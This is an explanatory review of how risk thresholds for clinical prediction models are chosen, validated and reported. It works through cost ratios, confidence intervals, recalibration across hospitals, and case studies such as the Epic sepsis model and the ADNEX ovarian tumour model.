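*Instruments for the assessment of suicide risk* provides a test of this objection. The review required a sensitivity above 80% and a specificity above 50%, because the reviewers considered it unacceptable to miss more than one in five people with future suicidal behaviour, given how serious it is. They describe these values as pragmatic. A test at both limits has a ratio of sensitivity to false alarm rate of 1.6. In Ross and colleagues' population, the calls require a ratio of 3.4 and therapy about 7, so a test could pass the review's standard and still not be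 worth using in primary care. The existing model, with 26% sensitivity at 95% specificity, has a ratio of 5.2. It is accurate enough for the calls but would fail the review's standard. *Development and validation of the Durham Risk Score* describes a newer score with 82% sensitivity and 86% specificity, a ratio of 5.9, which meets the review's standard and is accurate enough for the calls.

So the objection holds for levels that people choose because they sound responsible, but it is too strong for a level derived from the prevalence and r, like the 13% sensitivity for the breast cancer marker. Kerr, whose slides teach the derivation, is also one of Van Calster's co-authors, and the two positions are compatible. The derivation fixes a ratio, which gives a minimum sensitivity only for a particular specificity, population and decision. A hospital that copies the minimum without checking these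 may get the wrong answer, as the suicide example showed when the risk was halved.

Even a correctly derived minimum only separates useful tests from useless ones; it doesn't rank the useful ones. In the running example at r = 20, model A at 90% specificity and model B at 70% are both better than flagging everyone or nobody. A has the higher ratio of sensitivity to false alarm rate, 6 against 3, but B has the higher net benefit, 0.031 against 0.025.

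Vickers (2016), in *Incorporating Clinical Considerations into Statistical Analyses of Markers*, describes asking groups of statisticians to choose between a test with 78% sensitivity and 60% specificity and one with 82% and 50%. They could not answer, because the question gives neither the prevalence nor the cost ratio, r. The second test gains 4 points of sensitivity and loses 10 of specificity, so it is better only if r is above 2.5 × (1 − prevalence)/prevalence. This threshold is 2.5 at a prevalence of 50%, 10 at 20% and 47.5 at 5%.

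### When rarity sets the price of a miss

Many researchers avoid choosing r by picking the threshold from the data, often the one that maximizes the Youden index (sensitivity + specificity − 1). This index is balanced accuracy on a different scale, so it implies the same cost ratio, (1 − prevalence)/prevalence. For a calibrated model, the index is therefore highest when the threshold equals the prevalence.

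Van Calster and colleagues reject this use of the Youden index because sensitivity and specificity are almost never equally important in medicine. Wynants and colleagues' data illustrate the problem for a common outcome, since 41% of the ovarian tumours in their patients were malignant. At a threshold of 41%, where the Youden index would put it, ADNEX had a sensitivity of 83% and a specificity of 88%. Wynants and colleagues estimated that a missed cancer was 16 times as harmful as an unnecessary operation, which gives a threshold of 6%. At that threshold, sensitivity was 98% and specificity was 61%. In 1,000 women, the lower threshold would catch about 62 more cancers and raise about 159 more false alarms, or 2.6 per extra cancer. That is well below 16, so the Youden index sets the threshold far too high.

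For a rare outcome, the index instead gives missed cases too much weight. In ovarian screening, where 25 women in 100,000 have the cancer, it treats one missed cancer as equal to 3,999 unneeded operations, compared with nine in Kerr's example.

PhysioNet's 2026 challenge, described in *Screening for Cognitive Impairment During Sleep Studies*, used the same ratio. It asked teams to predict from a night's recordings whether a patient would be diagnosed with cognitive impairment one to six years later. One of its two metrics gives each prediction a reward that depends on p, the share of patients within two years of the patient's age who receive the diagnosis. The last two columns show the rewards for two invented values of p.

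| Result | Reward | p = 2% | p = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positive | 1/p − 1 | 49 | 4 |
| False positive | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| False negative | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| True negative | 1/(1 − p) − 1 | 0.02 | 0.25 |

For a patient with risk q, the expected reward is q/p − 1 with a flag and (1 − q)/(1 − p) − 1 without one, where p is the prevalence at the patient's age. Flagging is better when q is above p, so the threshold is again the prevalence, but now it varies with age. A miss counts 49 times as much as a false alarm at ages where 2% of patients receive the diagnosis, and 4 times as much where 20% do.

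This is useful for a competition because a team cannot score well just by predicting that old people will develop cognitive impairment. Flagging everyone of a given age earns an average reward of zero, as does flagging nobody, so the algorithm has to find information in the sleep recordings that age does not provide. But if p were 2% at age 60 and 20% at age 80, a clinic using the same rule would flag a 60-year-old with a 3% risk but not an 80-year-old with a 15% risk. That would make sense only if an early diagnosis helped the younger patient much more or a false alarm harmed the older one much more, and the reward contains no information about either.

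## Sampling error, changing thresholds and reporting

A study can only estimate how well a model performs at a given threshold or required specificity. The running example has 500 patients with the poor outcome, but many real studies have far fewer. Among 1,000 similar patients, about 50 would have the outcome, and model A at 90% specificity might identify 30 of them. The estimated sensitivity would still be 60%, but its 95% confidence interval would run from about 46% to 72%.

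This interval comes from the Agresti–Coull method. *Improved Confidence Intervals for the Sensitivity at a Fixed Level of Specificity* (Zhou and Qin, 2003) takes this method as its starting point. The method adds about two caught patients and two missed ones to the data, so the centre is 31.92/53.84 = 59.3%. The standard error is √(0.593 × 0.407/53.84) = 6.7 percentage points, and the interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side. With 300 of 500 patients caught, the interval would run from 56% to 64%.

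A study with 50 events could show that model A is better than model B at 90% specificity, where A would catch about 30 patients and B about 15. The study would probably fail to show B's advantage at 70% specificity, where A would catch about 40 and B about 45, yet that advantage is the one that matters when a miss is 50 times as harmful as a false alarm. Even if B caught all of A's 40 patients and five more, an exact test would give a p-value of 0.06.

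### The error from an estimated threshold

The interval of 46% to 72% treats the threshold as known. But a study that reports sensitivity at a fixed specificity has to estimate the threshold from its own patients without the outcome. Other patients would have given a different threshold, and therefore a different sensitivity. Zhou and Qin write out a variance formula, based on work by Linnet in 1987, that includes both sources of error:

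variance = S(1 − S)/m + (f₁/f₀)² × p(1 − p)/n

- S is the sensitivity at the required specificity.
- m is the number of patients with the outcome.
- p is the required specificity.
- n is the number of patients without the outcome.
- f₁ is the density of scores at the threshold among patients with the outcome, meaning the share of them per unit of score.
- f₀ is the same density among patients without the outcome.

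The term S(1 − S)/m is the error from the limited number of events, and the rest of the formula is the error from estimating the threshold. A threshold estimated from n patients gives a false alarm rate that is slightly too high or too low, with a variance of p(1 − p)/n. The ratio f₁/f₀ is the slope of the ROC curve at the threshold and converts an error in the false alarm rate into an error in sensitivity.

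Suppose a model's scores are normally distributed with equal variance in patients with and without the outcome, and its true sensitivity is 60% at 90% specificity. The slope of the ROC curve at that point is 2.2. The table shows the sampling error for a study with 50 events.

| Patients without the outcome | Variance from the events | Variance from the threshold | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.0048 | 0.0087 | ±23 points |
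| 200 | 0.0048 | 0.0022 | ±16 points |
| 950 | 0.0048 | 0.0005 | ±14 points |

The threshold adds almost no error when the sample includes 950 patients without the outcome, but with 50 it adds more error than the events do. This error grows as the required specificity rises, because the ROC curve is steeper near its left edge. For this model, the variance from the threshold is 1.6 times as large at 95% specificity as at 90%, and 2.7 times as large at 99%.

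Researchers who recruit patients with and without the outcome separately often choose equal numbers of each. Janes and Pepe, in *The optimal ratio of cases to controls for estimating the classification accuracy*, point out that equal numbers can be optimal for studying an association, but that the best ratio for estimating classification accuracy must be calculated differently. In the example above, the variance is lowest with about four patients without the outcome for every three with it. At 99% specificity, the best ratio is about eight to three.

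Zhou and Qin apply their method to a study of 60 patients with severe head injuries, 41 of whom had a poor outcome. The level of an enzyme in the fluid around the brain predicted a poor outcome with a sensitivity of 63% at 90% specificity. Only 19 patients had recovered well, so the specificity requirement allowed one false alarm. The 95% interval for the sensitivity was 43% to 84%. The Agresti–Coull interval, which leaves out the error in the threshold, would be 48% to 76%.

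They used the bootstrap, which imitates repeating the study, to get the wider interval. They drew a new sample from the patients with the outcome and another from those without it, both with replacement. They then found the threshold again, calculated the sensitivity and repeated the process several hundred times. The spread of these sensitivities gives the standard error. *Semiparametric Receiver Operating Characteristic Analysis* (2026) also samples the two groups separately, but takes the interval directly from the percentiles of the results.

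The bootstrap can fail in small studies. In a study of 21 melanomas and 51 harmless skin lesions, the estimated sensitivity was 71% at 90% specificity, but an older bootstrap method gave a confidence interval of 100% to 100%. Zhou and Qin's method gave 29% to 93%. They warn that their method is still unsatisfactory when the true sensitivity is 95% or more and the sample is small. This is a serious limitation because developers usually aim for a sensitivity in that range when a miss is much worse than a false alarm.

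A study can also fix the threshold and estimate both sensitivity and specificity. Robin, Turck and colleagues show the difference in *pROC* (2011), using a standard neurological score to predict poor outcomes six months later in 141 patients who had bled around the brain from a burst aneurysm.

| What is fixed | 95% interval for sensitivity | 95% interval for specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity of 90% | 32.8% to 68.8% | fixed |
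| Score threshold of 4.5 | 26.0% to 54.0% | 89.0% to 98.9% |

A researcher who wants to compare scores at the same specificity can use the upper row. A hospital that will use 4.5 as its cutoff needs the lower row, including the intervals for both sensitivity and specificity. Robin and colleagues say it would be wrong to report only the interval for sensitivity.

### Choosing the threshold on the test data

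Sampling error can make a model look better or worse than it really is. Choosing the best threshold on the same patients used to test the model usually makes it look better than it is, because the threshold that scores best does so partly by chance.

Levis, Bhandari and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool*, measured this effect with real data. They combined 100 studies of the questionnaire and treated the 44,503 participants as a complete population. In this population the Youden index was highest at a cutoff of 8, with a sensitivity of 80.4% and a specificity of 82.0%. They then drew 1,000 random samples of each of four sizes and calculated sensitivity both at each sample's best cutoff and at 8.

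| Participants per sample | Average error in sensitivity, best cutoff in the sample | Average error, cutoff fixed at 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | +6.4 points | −0.8 |
| 200 | +4.9 | +0.2 |
| 500 | +2.2 | +0.1 |
| 1,000 | +1.8 | −0.1 |

In samples of 100 participants, the best cutoff ranged from 2 to 21 and was 8 in only 17% of samples. Specificity was almost unbiased on average, partly because the nine in ten participants without depression provided more data to estimate it. The 100 real studies had a median of 194 participants and 28 cases, and their best cutoffs ranged from 3 to 18. Researchers often explain such differences by the type of patient, but Levis and colleagues show that chance alone can produce them.

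Fixing the specificity doesn't involve looking for the highest sensitivity, so this bias is smaller. But the estimated specificity can be too optimistic. In the earlier example with 20 patients without the outcome, the threshold was just above the third-highest score. On average, 3/21 = 14% of new patients without the outcome would score above that score, so the specificity would average 86% instead of the required 90%. With 950 such patients, the average would be 89.9%.

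The remedy is to fix the threshold on other patients before the test. *Sensor-Free Shockable Rhythm Classification During CPR Using the Existing ECG Channel* (2026) describes software that would let a defibrillator determine during chest compressions whether a shock is needed. The researchers used validation data to choose the threshold with the highest specificity among those that met the American Heart Association's minimum sensitivity. They then applied this threshold, 0.70, unchanged to the test patients. They used one threshold for all their data splits because a real defibrillator has only one.

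*Development and evaluation of low-volume tests to detect and characterize antibodies* did the same for COVID-19 blood tests. One threshold was the 99th percentile of results in blood taken before the pandemic, which should give a specificity of 99%. The researchers then tested this threshold in a separate blind evaluation.

With a threshold fixed in this way, the simple interval for 30 of 50 events, 46% to 72%, is correct. *Standardization of ELISA protocols for serosurveys of the SARS-CoV-2 pandemic* explains that exact binomial intervals require the threshold to be chosen on independent data. Its researchers had only one dataset, so they considered only a few thresholds, each a whole number of standard deviations above the mean of the negative samples. This limits the bias but does not remove it.

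### A limit that holds with stated confidence

Testing on a separate dataset removes the optimism, but the threshold may still allow more false alarms than intended. In *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, Tong, Feng and Li (2016) simulated 1,000 datasets of 1,000 patients each, with half the patients not having the outcome. In each dataset they chose the lowest threshold that kept the observed false alarm rate at or below 5%. About half of these thresholds had a true false alarm rate above 5%. Five-fold cross-validation, which averages the false alarm rate over five parts of the data, did no better.

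Their alternative uses the Neyman–Pearson approach from hypothesis testing, which limits one type of error and then minimises the other. It works with any model that gives a score:

1. Set aside n patients without the outcome, and train the model on other patients.
2. Score the n patients and sort their scores from lowest to highest.
3. Use the kth score as the threshold, so the model flags only patients who score above it.
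4. Choose the smallest k for which the chance of breaking the limit is acceptably low.

If the limit on the false alarm rate is α, the chance of breaking it is at most

v(k) = Σ (from j = k to n) C(n, j) × (1 − α)ʲ × αⁿ⁻ʲ

C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j patients from n. The formula comes from comparing the chosen threshold with the ideal one, which exactly a fraction α of all patients without the outcome would exceed. The chosen threshold is too low only if at least k of the n scores fall below the ideal threshold. Each score does so with probability 1 − α, so the formula is a binomial probability.

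The strictest threshold is the highest of the n scores. The chance of breaking the limit is then (1 − α)ⁿ. For a 5% limit at 95% confidence, 0.95ⁿ must be at most 0.05, so n must be at least 59. With fewer patients, this method cannot give the guarantee. A 10% limit requires 29 patients at the same confidence. Tong and colleagues print 45 for this case, which is the number for a 5% limit at 90% confidence. *Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018), a follow-up paper, adds that the number of patients used for training affects how well the model detects the outcome but not the guarantee.

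The guarantee increases the number of missed cases. The next table shows the effect of applying a 5% limit to the model with normally distributed scores, which has a sensitivity of 46% when the false alarm rate is exactly 5%.

| Patients set aside | False alarms allowed, ordinary method | False alarms allowed for 95% confidence | Average sensitivity with the guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 2 | 0 | about 24% |
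| 200 | 10 | 4 | about 33% |
| 1,000 | 50 | 38 | about 41% |

With only 59 patients, the guarantee would make the model miss nearly half the cases it could have caught. This may be acceptable when a false alarm could lead doctors to withdraw life support, as in predicting recovery from coma, but it makes little sense when a miss is more harmful than a false alarm.

In that case the same method can limit misses instead. Tong and colleagues give cancer diagnosis as an example where missed cancers are the error to control. The researcher sets aside patients with the outcome and puts the threshold at or just below their lowest scores. Guaranteeing a sensitivity above 99% with 95% confidence requires at least 299 of these patients, the smallest n for which 0.99ⁿ is at most 0.05. Showing the same sensitivity for a threshold fixed beforehand also requires 299 patients with the outcome if the model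 catches them all, or 473 if it misses one.

At a prevalence of 5%, a study needs about 6,000 patients to observe 299 events. Showing that sensitivity is above 95% requires 59 events, or about 1,200 patients. Few studies of rare outcomes can therefore support a claim that a model misses almost no poor outcomes.

Tong and colleagues also applied the method to gene activity in 498 samples of neuroblastoma, a childhood cancer, of which 176 came from high-risk patients. They wanted 90% confidence that at most 10% of high-risk samples would be classified as lower-risk. In 100 random splits of the data, the method usually kept the observed miss rate within this limit but increased errors on the lower-risk samples.

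### The same threshold at another hospital

These guarantees assume that future patients come from the same population as the patients set aside. Riley and colleagues explain that a model's predicted risks may be wrong in a new population because the mix of patients may differ, the outcome may be more or less common, or hospitals may measure the predictors or define the outcome differently.

A change in prevalence alone affects the alert rate at a given score threshold, but not sensitivity or specificity. A change in case mix can also alter sensitivity and specificity, as the Epic sepsis model's results by age showed. Miscalibration changes which patients a risk threshold selects.

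*Explainable machine learning and multivariable logistic regression* describes a model for identifying chronic lung disease in postmenopausal women. The researchers set a threshold of 9.8% for community screening and applied it unchanged to 650 patients at a clinic in China, 111 of whom had the disease. The model flagged 16 of every 100 patients. Its specificity was 88%, but its sensitivity was 37%, which means it missed 70 of the 111 cases.

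The cause was mainly poor calibration, since the disease was 2.8 times as common as the model predicted. Using a threshold of 9.8% means treating a miss as about nine times as harmful as a false alarm. At that threshold, the model's net benefit was 0.052, compared with 0.081 for flagging everyone. Checking only whether specificity was high enough would not have revealed this problem.

*An explainable and leakage-aware machine learning model for early risk stratification* tested a model that predicts which thyroid cancers will not respond to radioactive iodine. The model's calibration changed even though prevalence hardly did.

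| Patients | Average predicted risk | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Internal test set | 7.3% | 15.6% |
| External site | 24.1% | 14.8% |

The model underestimated risk by half at one site and overestimated it by more than half at the other. A threshold that suited the first site would probably flag far too many patients at the second. Adjusting for prevalence would not have helped, because the outcome was about equally common at both sites.

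*Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* reports a more extreme failure in a bedside alert system. At the configured threshold of 0.72, almost no patient data in a new cohort triggered an alert, and F1 was only 0.078, although the model's discrimination and calibration were intact in that cohort. The system was meant to use the threshold with the highest F1, but for calibrated risks that threshold is never above 0.5. The 0.72 threshold was therefore probably chosen using scores on a different scale.

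Thresholds can also become outdated at the hospital that set them. In a June 2026 editorial, *Why almost all ML models for medicine are wrong*, Cabitza, Jurman and colleagues point out that treatments, diagnostic criteria, laboratory equipment and patients change over time. They recommend monitoring models after deployment and checking calibration near the thresholds doctors use, since a model that is well calibrated on average can still be poorly calibrated there.

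### Recalibrating the risks or resetting the threshold

A hospital that finds such a problem can correct the predicted risks or move the threshold. The usual form of recalibration is a logistic regression on local patients:

new log odds = a + b × old log odds

The constant a raises or lowers every predicted risk, and b spreads the risks out or brings them closer together. As long as b is positive, patients stay in the same order, so a hospital can flag the same patients by moving the threshold instead of recalibrating the model. In the Chinese lung disease data, the reported calibration figures imply that an actual risk of 9.8% corresponded to a predicted risk of 3% or 4%. Lowering the threshold to 3% or 4% would have flagged about the same patients as recalibrating the model and keeping the threshold at 9.8%.

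The two approaches differ when the hospital resets the threshold to restore a specificity or alert rate. Suppose the prevalence in the running example rises from 5% to 10% while model A's ROC curve stays the same. The hospital uses a risk threshold of 8% (r = 11.5). Model A still predicts 5% for its middle group, although that group's actual risk is now 10%.

| Response | Alerts per 100 patients | Missed | False alarms | Total cost at r = 11.5 |
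|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | 15 | 400 | 900 | 5,500 |
| Reset the threshold to keep 90% specificity | 15 | 400 | 900 | 5,500 |
| Reset it to keep 12.5 alerts per 100 | 12.5 | 500 | 750 | 6,500 |
| Recalibrate and keep the 8% threshold | 35 | 200 | 2,700 | 5,000 |

Specificity is still 90% after the change, so a hospital that monitors only specificity would do nothing. Restoring the old alert rate makes matters worse, because the hospital would raise fewer alerts per case just when more patients are ill. Recalibration gives the lowest weighted total of missed outcomes and false alarms, but only if staff can handle 35 alerts per 100 patients. If they can't, the hospital should set the threshold by how many alerts they can handle.

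Resetting the threshold to an alert rate requires only the scores of recent patients, whereas recalibration also requires their outcomes and enough events to estimate a and b. The benefit of recalibration is also easy to overestimate. *Construction and Validation of a TyG-ALT-Based Diagnostic Risk-Stratification Model* recalibrated a model for fatty liver disease on 116 patients at a new site. The calibration intercept became exactly 0 and the slope exactly 1, the ideal values. But logistic recalibration always gives these values when it is checked on the same patients used to fit it, as seems to have happened here. The Brier score, which also reflects how well the model separates patients with and without the disease, improved only from 0.191 to 0.187.

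*Before Sepsis Strikes*, a review of models for predicting sepsis after abdominal surgery, describes PERISCOPE, a model whose performance differed between hospitals and improved after it was adapted to local data. The review adds that any adapted model needs to be validated again. A reset threshold also needs to be validated again, because it too is estimated from a limited number of patients.

### What to report about a threshold

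TRIPOD+AI, the guideline for reporting prediction models, recommends that authors state whether a model produces probabilities or classifications and explain how they chose any thresholds. It also recommends reporting confidence intervals and details of any recalibration. STARD-AI, published in 2025, covers diagnostic accuracy studies of AI. Like the earlier STARD guideline, it recommends that authors justify their cutoffs and say whether they specified them in advance.

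Regulators focus more on the product than on the research article. The EU's AI Act requires the instructions for a high-risk system to state its accuracy and the metrics used, but doesn't prescribe a metric or threshold. The US Food and Drug Administration lets manufacturers seek advance authorisation for planned changes to a model. A manufacturer's plan could include adjusting the threshold at each hospital, provided it explains how the manufacturer will test the change.

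*A tailored fit that doesn't fit all* (Arredondo Montero, 2025) finds that researchers frequently choose and test a threshold on the same data, and that reviewers then wrongly rate the study as having a low risk of bias. Some reviewers assume that a threshold was set in advance because the article states it. Arredondo Montero recommends declaring when the threshold was set, justifying it, validating it on independent data and reporting performance at other thresholds.

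Reporting several thresholds also helps readers who weigh missed outcomes against false alarms differently from the authors. For the ovarian tumour model ADNEX, Wynants and colleagues tabulated sensitivity, specificity and both predictive values, with confidence intervals, at eight thresholds. Levis and colleagues recommend reporting every possible cutoff, because authors otherwise tend to publish only the cutoffs that performed well in their sample.

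For the threshold a study recommends, one sentence can contain the essential facts. For model B in the running example, with a cost ratio of 50, it could read:

> The risk threshold was set at 2% before the study, on the basis that one missed outcome is as bad as about 50 false alarms. At this threshold, the model flagged 33 of every 100 patients. It missed 50 of the 500 patients with the outcome (sensitivity 90%, 95% interval 87% to 92%) and falsely flagged 2,850 of the 9,500 without it (specificity 70%, 95% interval 69% to 71%).

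A reader with a different cost ratio can use the two error counts to recalculate the total cost, and a hospital can use the alert rate to judge whether its staff could respond. If the authors had instead chosen the threshold on the same patients to reach a specificity of 70%, they would have to say so and use a bootstrap interval for the sensitivity.

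## How much the choice of metric matters in practice

The choice of metric can change which model ranks first and whether a hospital uses a model, which in turn can affect patients. Researchers often compare how metrics rank models, but they rarely follow patients to see whether the higher-ranked model benefited them more.

### Eight models in the same order

Al-Masud, Lopez Alcaraz and Strodthoff (2025), in *Benchmarking ECG FMs*, compared eight electrocardiogram foundation models, which are trained on a large body of data and then adapted to particular tasks. They ranked the models mainly by AUC, but in an appendix they checked whether a metric closer to clinical use would change the order. For each of 71 labels in a public dataset, they set every model's threshold to reach 80% sensitivity, then averaged each model's specificities. The models ranked in the same order as by AUC.

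The models' AUCs on this dataset ranged from about 0.89 to 0.95, and wide gaps make ROC curves less likely to cross. Averaging over 71 labels also makes agreement more likely, because a crossing on one label can cancel a crossing on another. But the agreement covers only 80% sensitivity, which means missing one case in five. The researchers used 80% for every label for simplicity, and say that a clinic should set the threshold separately for each disease. The models could rank differently at 95% or 99% sensitivity.

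Ranking the models by F1 at the same thresholds gave a similar but not identical order to ranking them by specificity. The differences must come from averaging over labels that differ in prevalence, because the two rankings are always the same for a single label. When sensitivity is fixed, every model has the same number of true positives and misses, so the model with the fewest false alarms has both the highest specificity and the highest F1. Here is an invented example with two labels, again at 80% sensitivity.

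| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity, label with 1% prevalence | 95% | 85% |
| Specificity, label with 30% prevalence | 80% | 92% |
| Average specificity | 87.5% | 88.5% |
| F1, label with 1% prevalence | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| F1, label with 30% prevalence | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| Average F1 | 0.47 | 0.45 |

Model Y has the higher average specificity, and model X has the higher average F1. Al-Masud and colleagues trust specificity more because positive predictive value, which is used to calculate F1, depends on how common each condition is in the dataset, and their dataset does not reflect the general population.

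### Early warning scores in a different order

Hospitals use early warning scores to find patients who are about to deteriorate. In 2024, Edelson, Churpek and colleagues compared six of them on 362,926 hospital stays in the Yale New Haven system. Some, such as the National Early Warning Score (NEWS) and the older Modified Early Warning Score (MEWS), add up points for abnormal vital signs. Others, such as eCART and the Epic Deterioration Index, use machine learning or regression on many more variables.

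eCART had the highest AUC (0.895), MEWS had the lowest (0.757), and the Epic index was in between (0.808). When all the scores were matched to the sensitivity of a NEWS of 5, a common trigger for an urgent review, eCART had a positive predictive value of 17.3%, or about 5 false alarms for every correct one. The Epic index had the lowest value, 6.3%, or about 15 false alarms for every correct one. It also ranked last when the scores were matched to the specificity of a NEWS of 7.

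A hospital choosing between MEWS and the Epic index would therefore pick the Epic index if it compared AUCs, but MEWS if it compared false alarms at the usual trigger. MEWS has few distinct values, so many patients have tied scores, which may partly explain its low AUC. eCART ranked first on both measures. Edelson and Churpek helped to develop eCART, so it would be useful for other researchers to repeat the comparison.

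A model that is better along the whole ROC curve stays ahead under most metrics. The choice matters more when AUCs are close, as with the two preeclampsia algorithms whose ranking reversed between a 10% and a 20% false positive rate. It also matters when a metric depends on prevalence or on an unstated cost ratio. The F score study by Assel and Vickers used invented tests to show how misleading F1 can be. The real comparisons here suggest that complete reversals are less common than small ones.

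### ADNEX before and after recalibration

The ovarian tumour model ADNEX shows how a metric can affect a decision about a single model. In the validation by Van Calster and colleagues, 49% of the 894 women had a malignant tumour and the AUC was 0.91. The predicted risks were too low on average, adding up to about 353 cancers when there were 434. The researchers therefore recalibrated the model with a logistic regression and applied the 10% threshold again.

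| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Missed cancers | 20 | 7 |
| False alarms | 164 | 269 |
| Sensitivity | 95.4% | 98.4% |
| Specificity | 64.3% | 41.5% |
| Accuracy | 79% | 69% |
| F1 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| Matthews correlation coefficient | 0.63 | 0.48 |
| AUC | 0.911 | 0.911 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.133 | 0.118 |
| Net benefit | 0.443 | 0.444 |

Before recalibration, a predicted risk of 10% corresponded to an actual risk of about 20%, so the model failed to flag many women whose risk was above the intended threshold. Recalibration added 118 women to the flagged group, of whom 13 (11%) had cancer.

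Extra flags raise accuracy only if more than 50% of them are correct, F1 only if that share is above half the current F1 (41%), and net benefit only if it is above the 10% threshold. At 11%, the extra flags lowered accuracy and F1 and slightly raised net benefit. The Brier score, which does not use the threshold, improved because the predicted risks were closer to the outcomes.

Accuracy fell by ten percentage points, and a team watching that metric would probably have gone back to the old version. The fall was misleading, because the new version was no worse by the doctors' own ratio of nine false alarms to one miss (r = 9). Recalibration avoided 13 misses, equivalent to 117 false alarms, and added 105 false alarms. The net gain of 12 false alarms in 894 women is too small to matter, and it is slightly overstated because the same women were used for recalibration and testing.

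AUC doesn't show whether using ADNEX is better than giving every woman advanced surgery, which would miss no cancers and raise 460 false alarms. At r = 9, the original model's errors add up to 20 × 9 + 164 = 344 units. The difference is equivalent to about 130 fewer unnecessary advanced operations per 1,000 women, with no extra missed cancers. Surgeons can weigh that figure against the effort of using the model, which they could not do with an AUC of 0.91.

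### The first Epic sepsis model

Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The company reported AUCs between 0.76 and 0.83 from three sites. Outside researchers found lower values. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three studies and obtained an AUC of 0.65, with very large differences between sites.

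At the University of Michigan, the AUC was 0.63 over 38,455 hospital stays, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. Part of the gap with Epic's figures came from how sepsis was defined. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes alone, which they considered imprecise and not clinically meaningful. Changing what counts as a case can therefore move the AUC more than most changes to a model do.

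At an alert score of 6, the model flagged 6,971 stays (18%). It caught 843 sepsis cases and missed 1,709, for a sensitivity of 33% and a positive predictive value of 12%. It raised 7.3 false alarms for each case it caught, so the alert was better than no alert only if the cost ratio r was above 7.3. Flagging every patient would have caught the other 1,709 cases, with 17.4 additional false alarms for each, so the alert was worse than flagging everyone if r was above 17.4.

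Sensitivity and positive predictive value also don't measure timing. In two emergency departments in Houston, a sepsis model's median alert came 0 minutes before the doctors needed it, and the model caught 15% of cases within a six-hour window. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* cites widely varying results for sepsis alerts in emergency departments, with sensitivities from 10% to 100% and positive predictive values from 5.8% to 54%.

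### The second version

Epic's second version, from 2022, switched to gradient-boosted trees, and each health system can tune it to its own patients. By August 2025, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the original. Wong and colleagues ran both versions on the same patients in four health systems, with each set to a sensitivity of 60%. The new version had AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one, and positive predictive values of 13% to 26%, compared with 7% to 14%. It was better at every site, at every threshold and on every metric, so any of the metrics would have led to the same choice.

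The metrics disagree about where the new version works best.

| Health system | Stays with sepsis | AUC | Specificity | Positive predictive value | False alarms per case caught | Alerts per case in the next 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 83% | 13% | 6.7 | 35 |
| Oregon | 6.4% | 0.85 | 88% | 26% | 2.8 | 26 |
| Emory | 3.5% | 0.90 | 94% | 25% | 3.0 | 22 |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 96% | 20% | 4.0 | 21 |

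MetroHealth has the highest AUC and specificity, but a flagged patient is more likely to have sepsis in Oregon, where sepsis is more than three times as common. The last column counts every alert separately and looks only 12 hours ahead, which gives 21 to 35 alerts for each case caught. That figure falls to 4 to 8 if the alert only has to identify patients who develop sepsis at some point in their stay. Wong and colleagues suggest the longer horizon for actions such as adding a patient to a watchlist. An alert that interrupts a nurse needs the 12-hour horizon.

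Michigan's results for the two versions also show that a model can improve with little change in its positive predictive value. Specificity was 83% in both studies and sensitivity rose from 33% to 60%, but positive predictive value rose only from 12% to 13% because fewer patients in the later study had sepsis. The comparison is rough, since the studies covered different patients and defined sepsis differently.

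The 60% sensitivity leaves out some patients with sepsis. The model can't give a reliable score in the first hour without a blood count, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who developed sepsis before they had one. This removed 30% of the sepsis cases at Michigan. If those cases count as misses, sensitivity there falls to about 42%.

A sensitivity of 60% is also low for an illness in which a miss can be fatal. In Oregon, the setting in the table is better than flagging everyone only if r is below about 32. A hospital with an r of 50 could still use the model, but it would need to lower the alert score and accept more false alarms. Wong and colleagues chose 60% to compare sites on equal terms, and a hospital that copied it as a target would adopt a value of r that nobody had considered.

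### One model with three AUCs

Tuttle and colleagues tested the second version at three hospitals near Boston, without local tuning. The AUC was 0.86 when they counted each hospital stay once and 0.62 when they checked the score hour by hour. It fell to 0.53, barely better than chance, when they simulated silencing the system for eight hours after each alert, a common way of reducing alerts.

The high figure depends on time windows that can only be chosen once the outcome is known. For patients who developed sepsis, the analysis used the highest score in the eight hours before it began, so it did not count a false alarm two days earlier. For the others, it used the highest score of the whole stay. Patients without sepsis also had shorter stays (a median of under 5 hours, against nearly 7 days), so they had less time to reach a high score.

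Silencing made the results worse because patients who later develop sepsis often trigger an early alert, and the silence then covers the hours when a warning would be useful. A hospital would probably make opposite decisions based on an AUC of 0.86 and one of 0.53, even though both come from the same scores and patients. The hourly figures are not necessarily the right ones either, because they depend on the chosen time window. The analysis should match how the hospital will deliver the alerts.

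### What happened to patients after the alerts

None of these validations measured whether patients lived longer. Other researchers have done so for a few sepsis alerts.

MetroHealth tested its original sepsis warning system in a randomised trial before the second Epic version existed, and Tarabichi and colleagues reported the results in 2022. For about half of the 598 emergency patients, a flag appeared in the electronic record and a pharmacist received a message. These patients got antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours for the rest. They also spent more days alive and out of hospital over the next four weeks (24.1 against 22.5). The trial was small and at one centre, but random allocation makes it stronger evidence than a comparison over time.

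Boussina and colleagues studied two emergency departments at the University of California San Diego before and after they began using COMPOSER, a deep learning model. In-hospital mortality among patients with sepsis was 1.9 percentage points lower than expected (confidence interval 0.3 to 3.5), a relative fall of 17%. Patients were also more likely to receive the full set of recommended treatments. The study had no randomised control group, so other changes in care during those years could have caused some of the fall.

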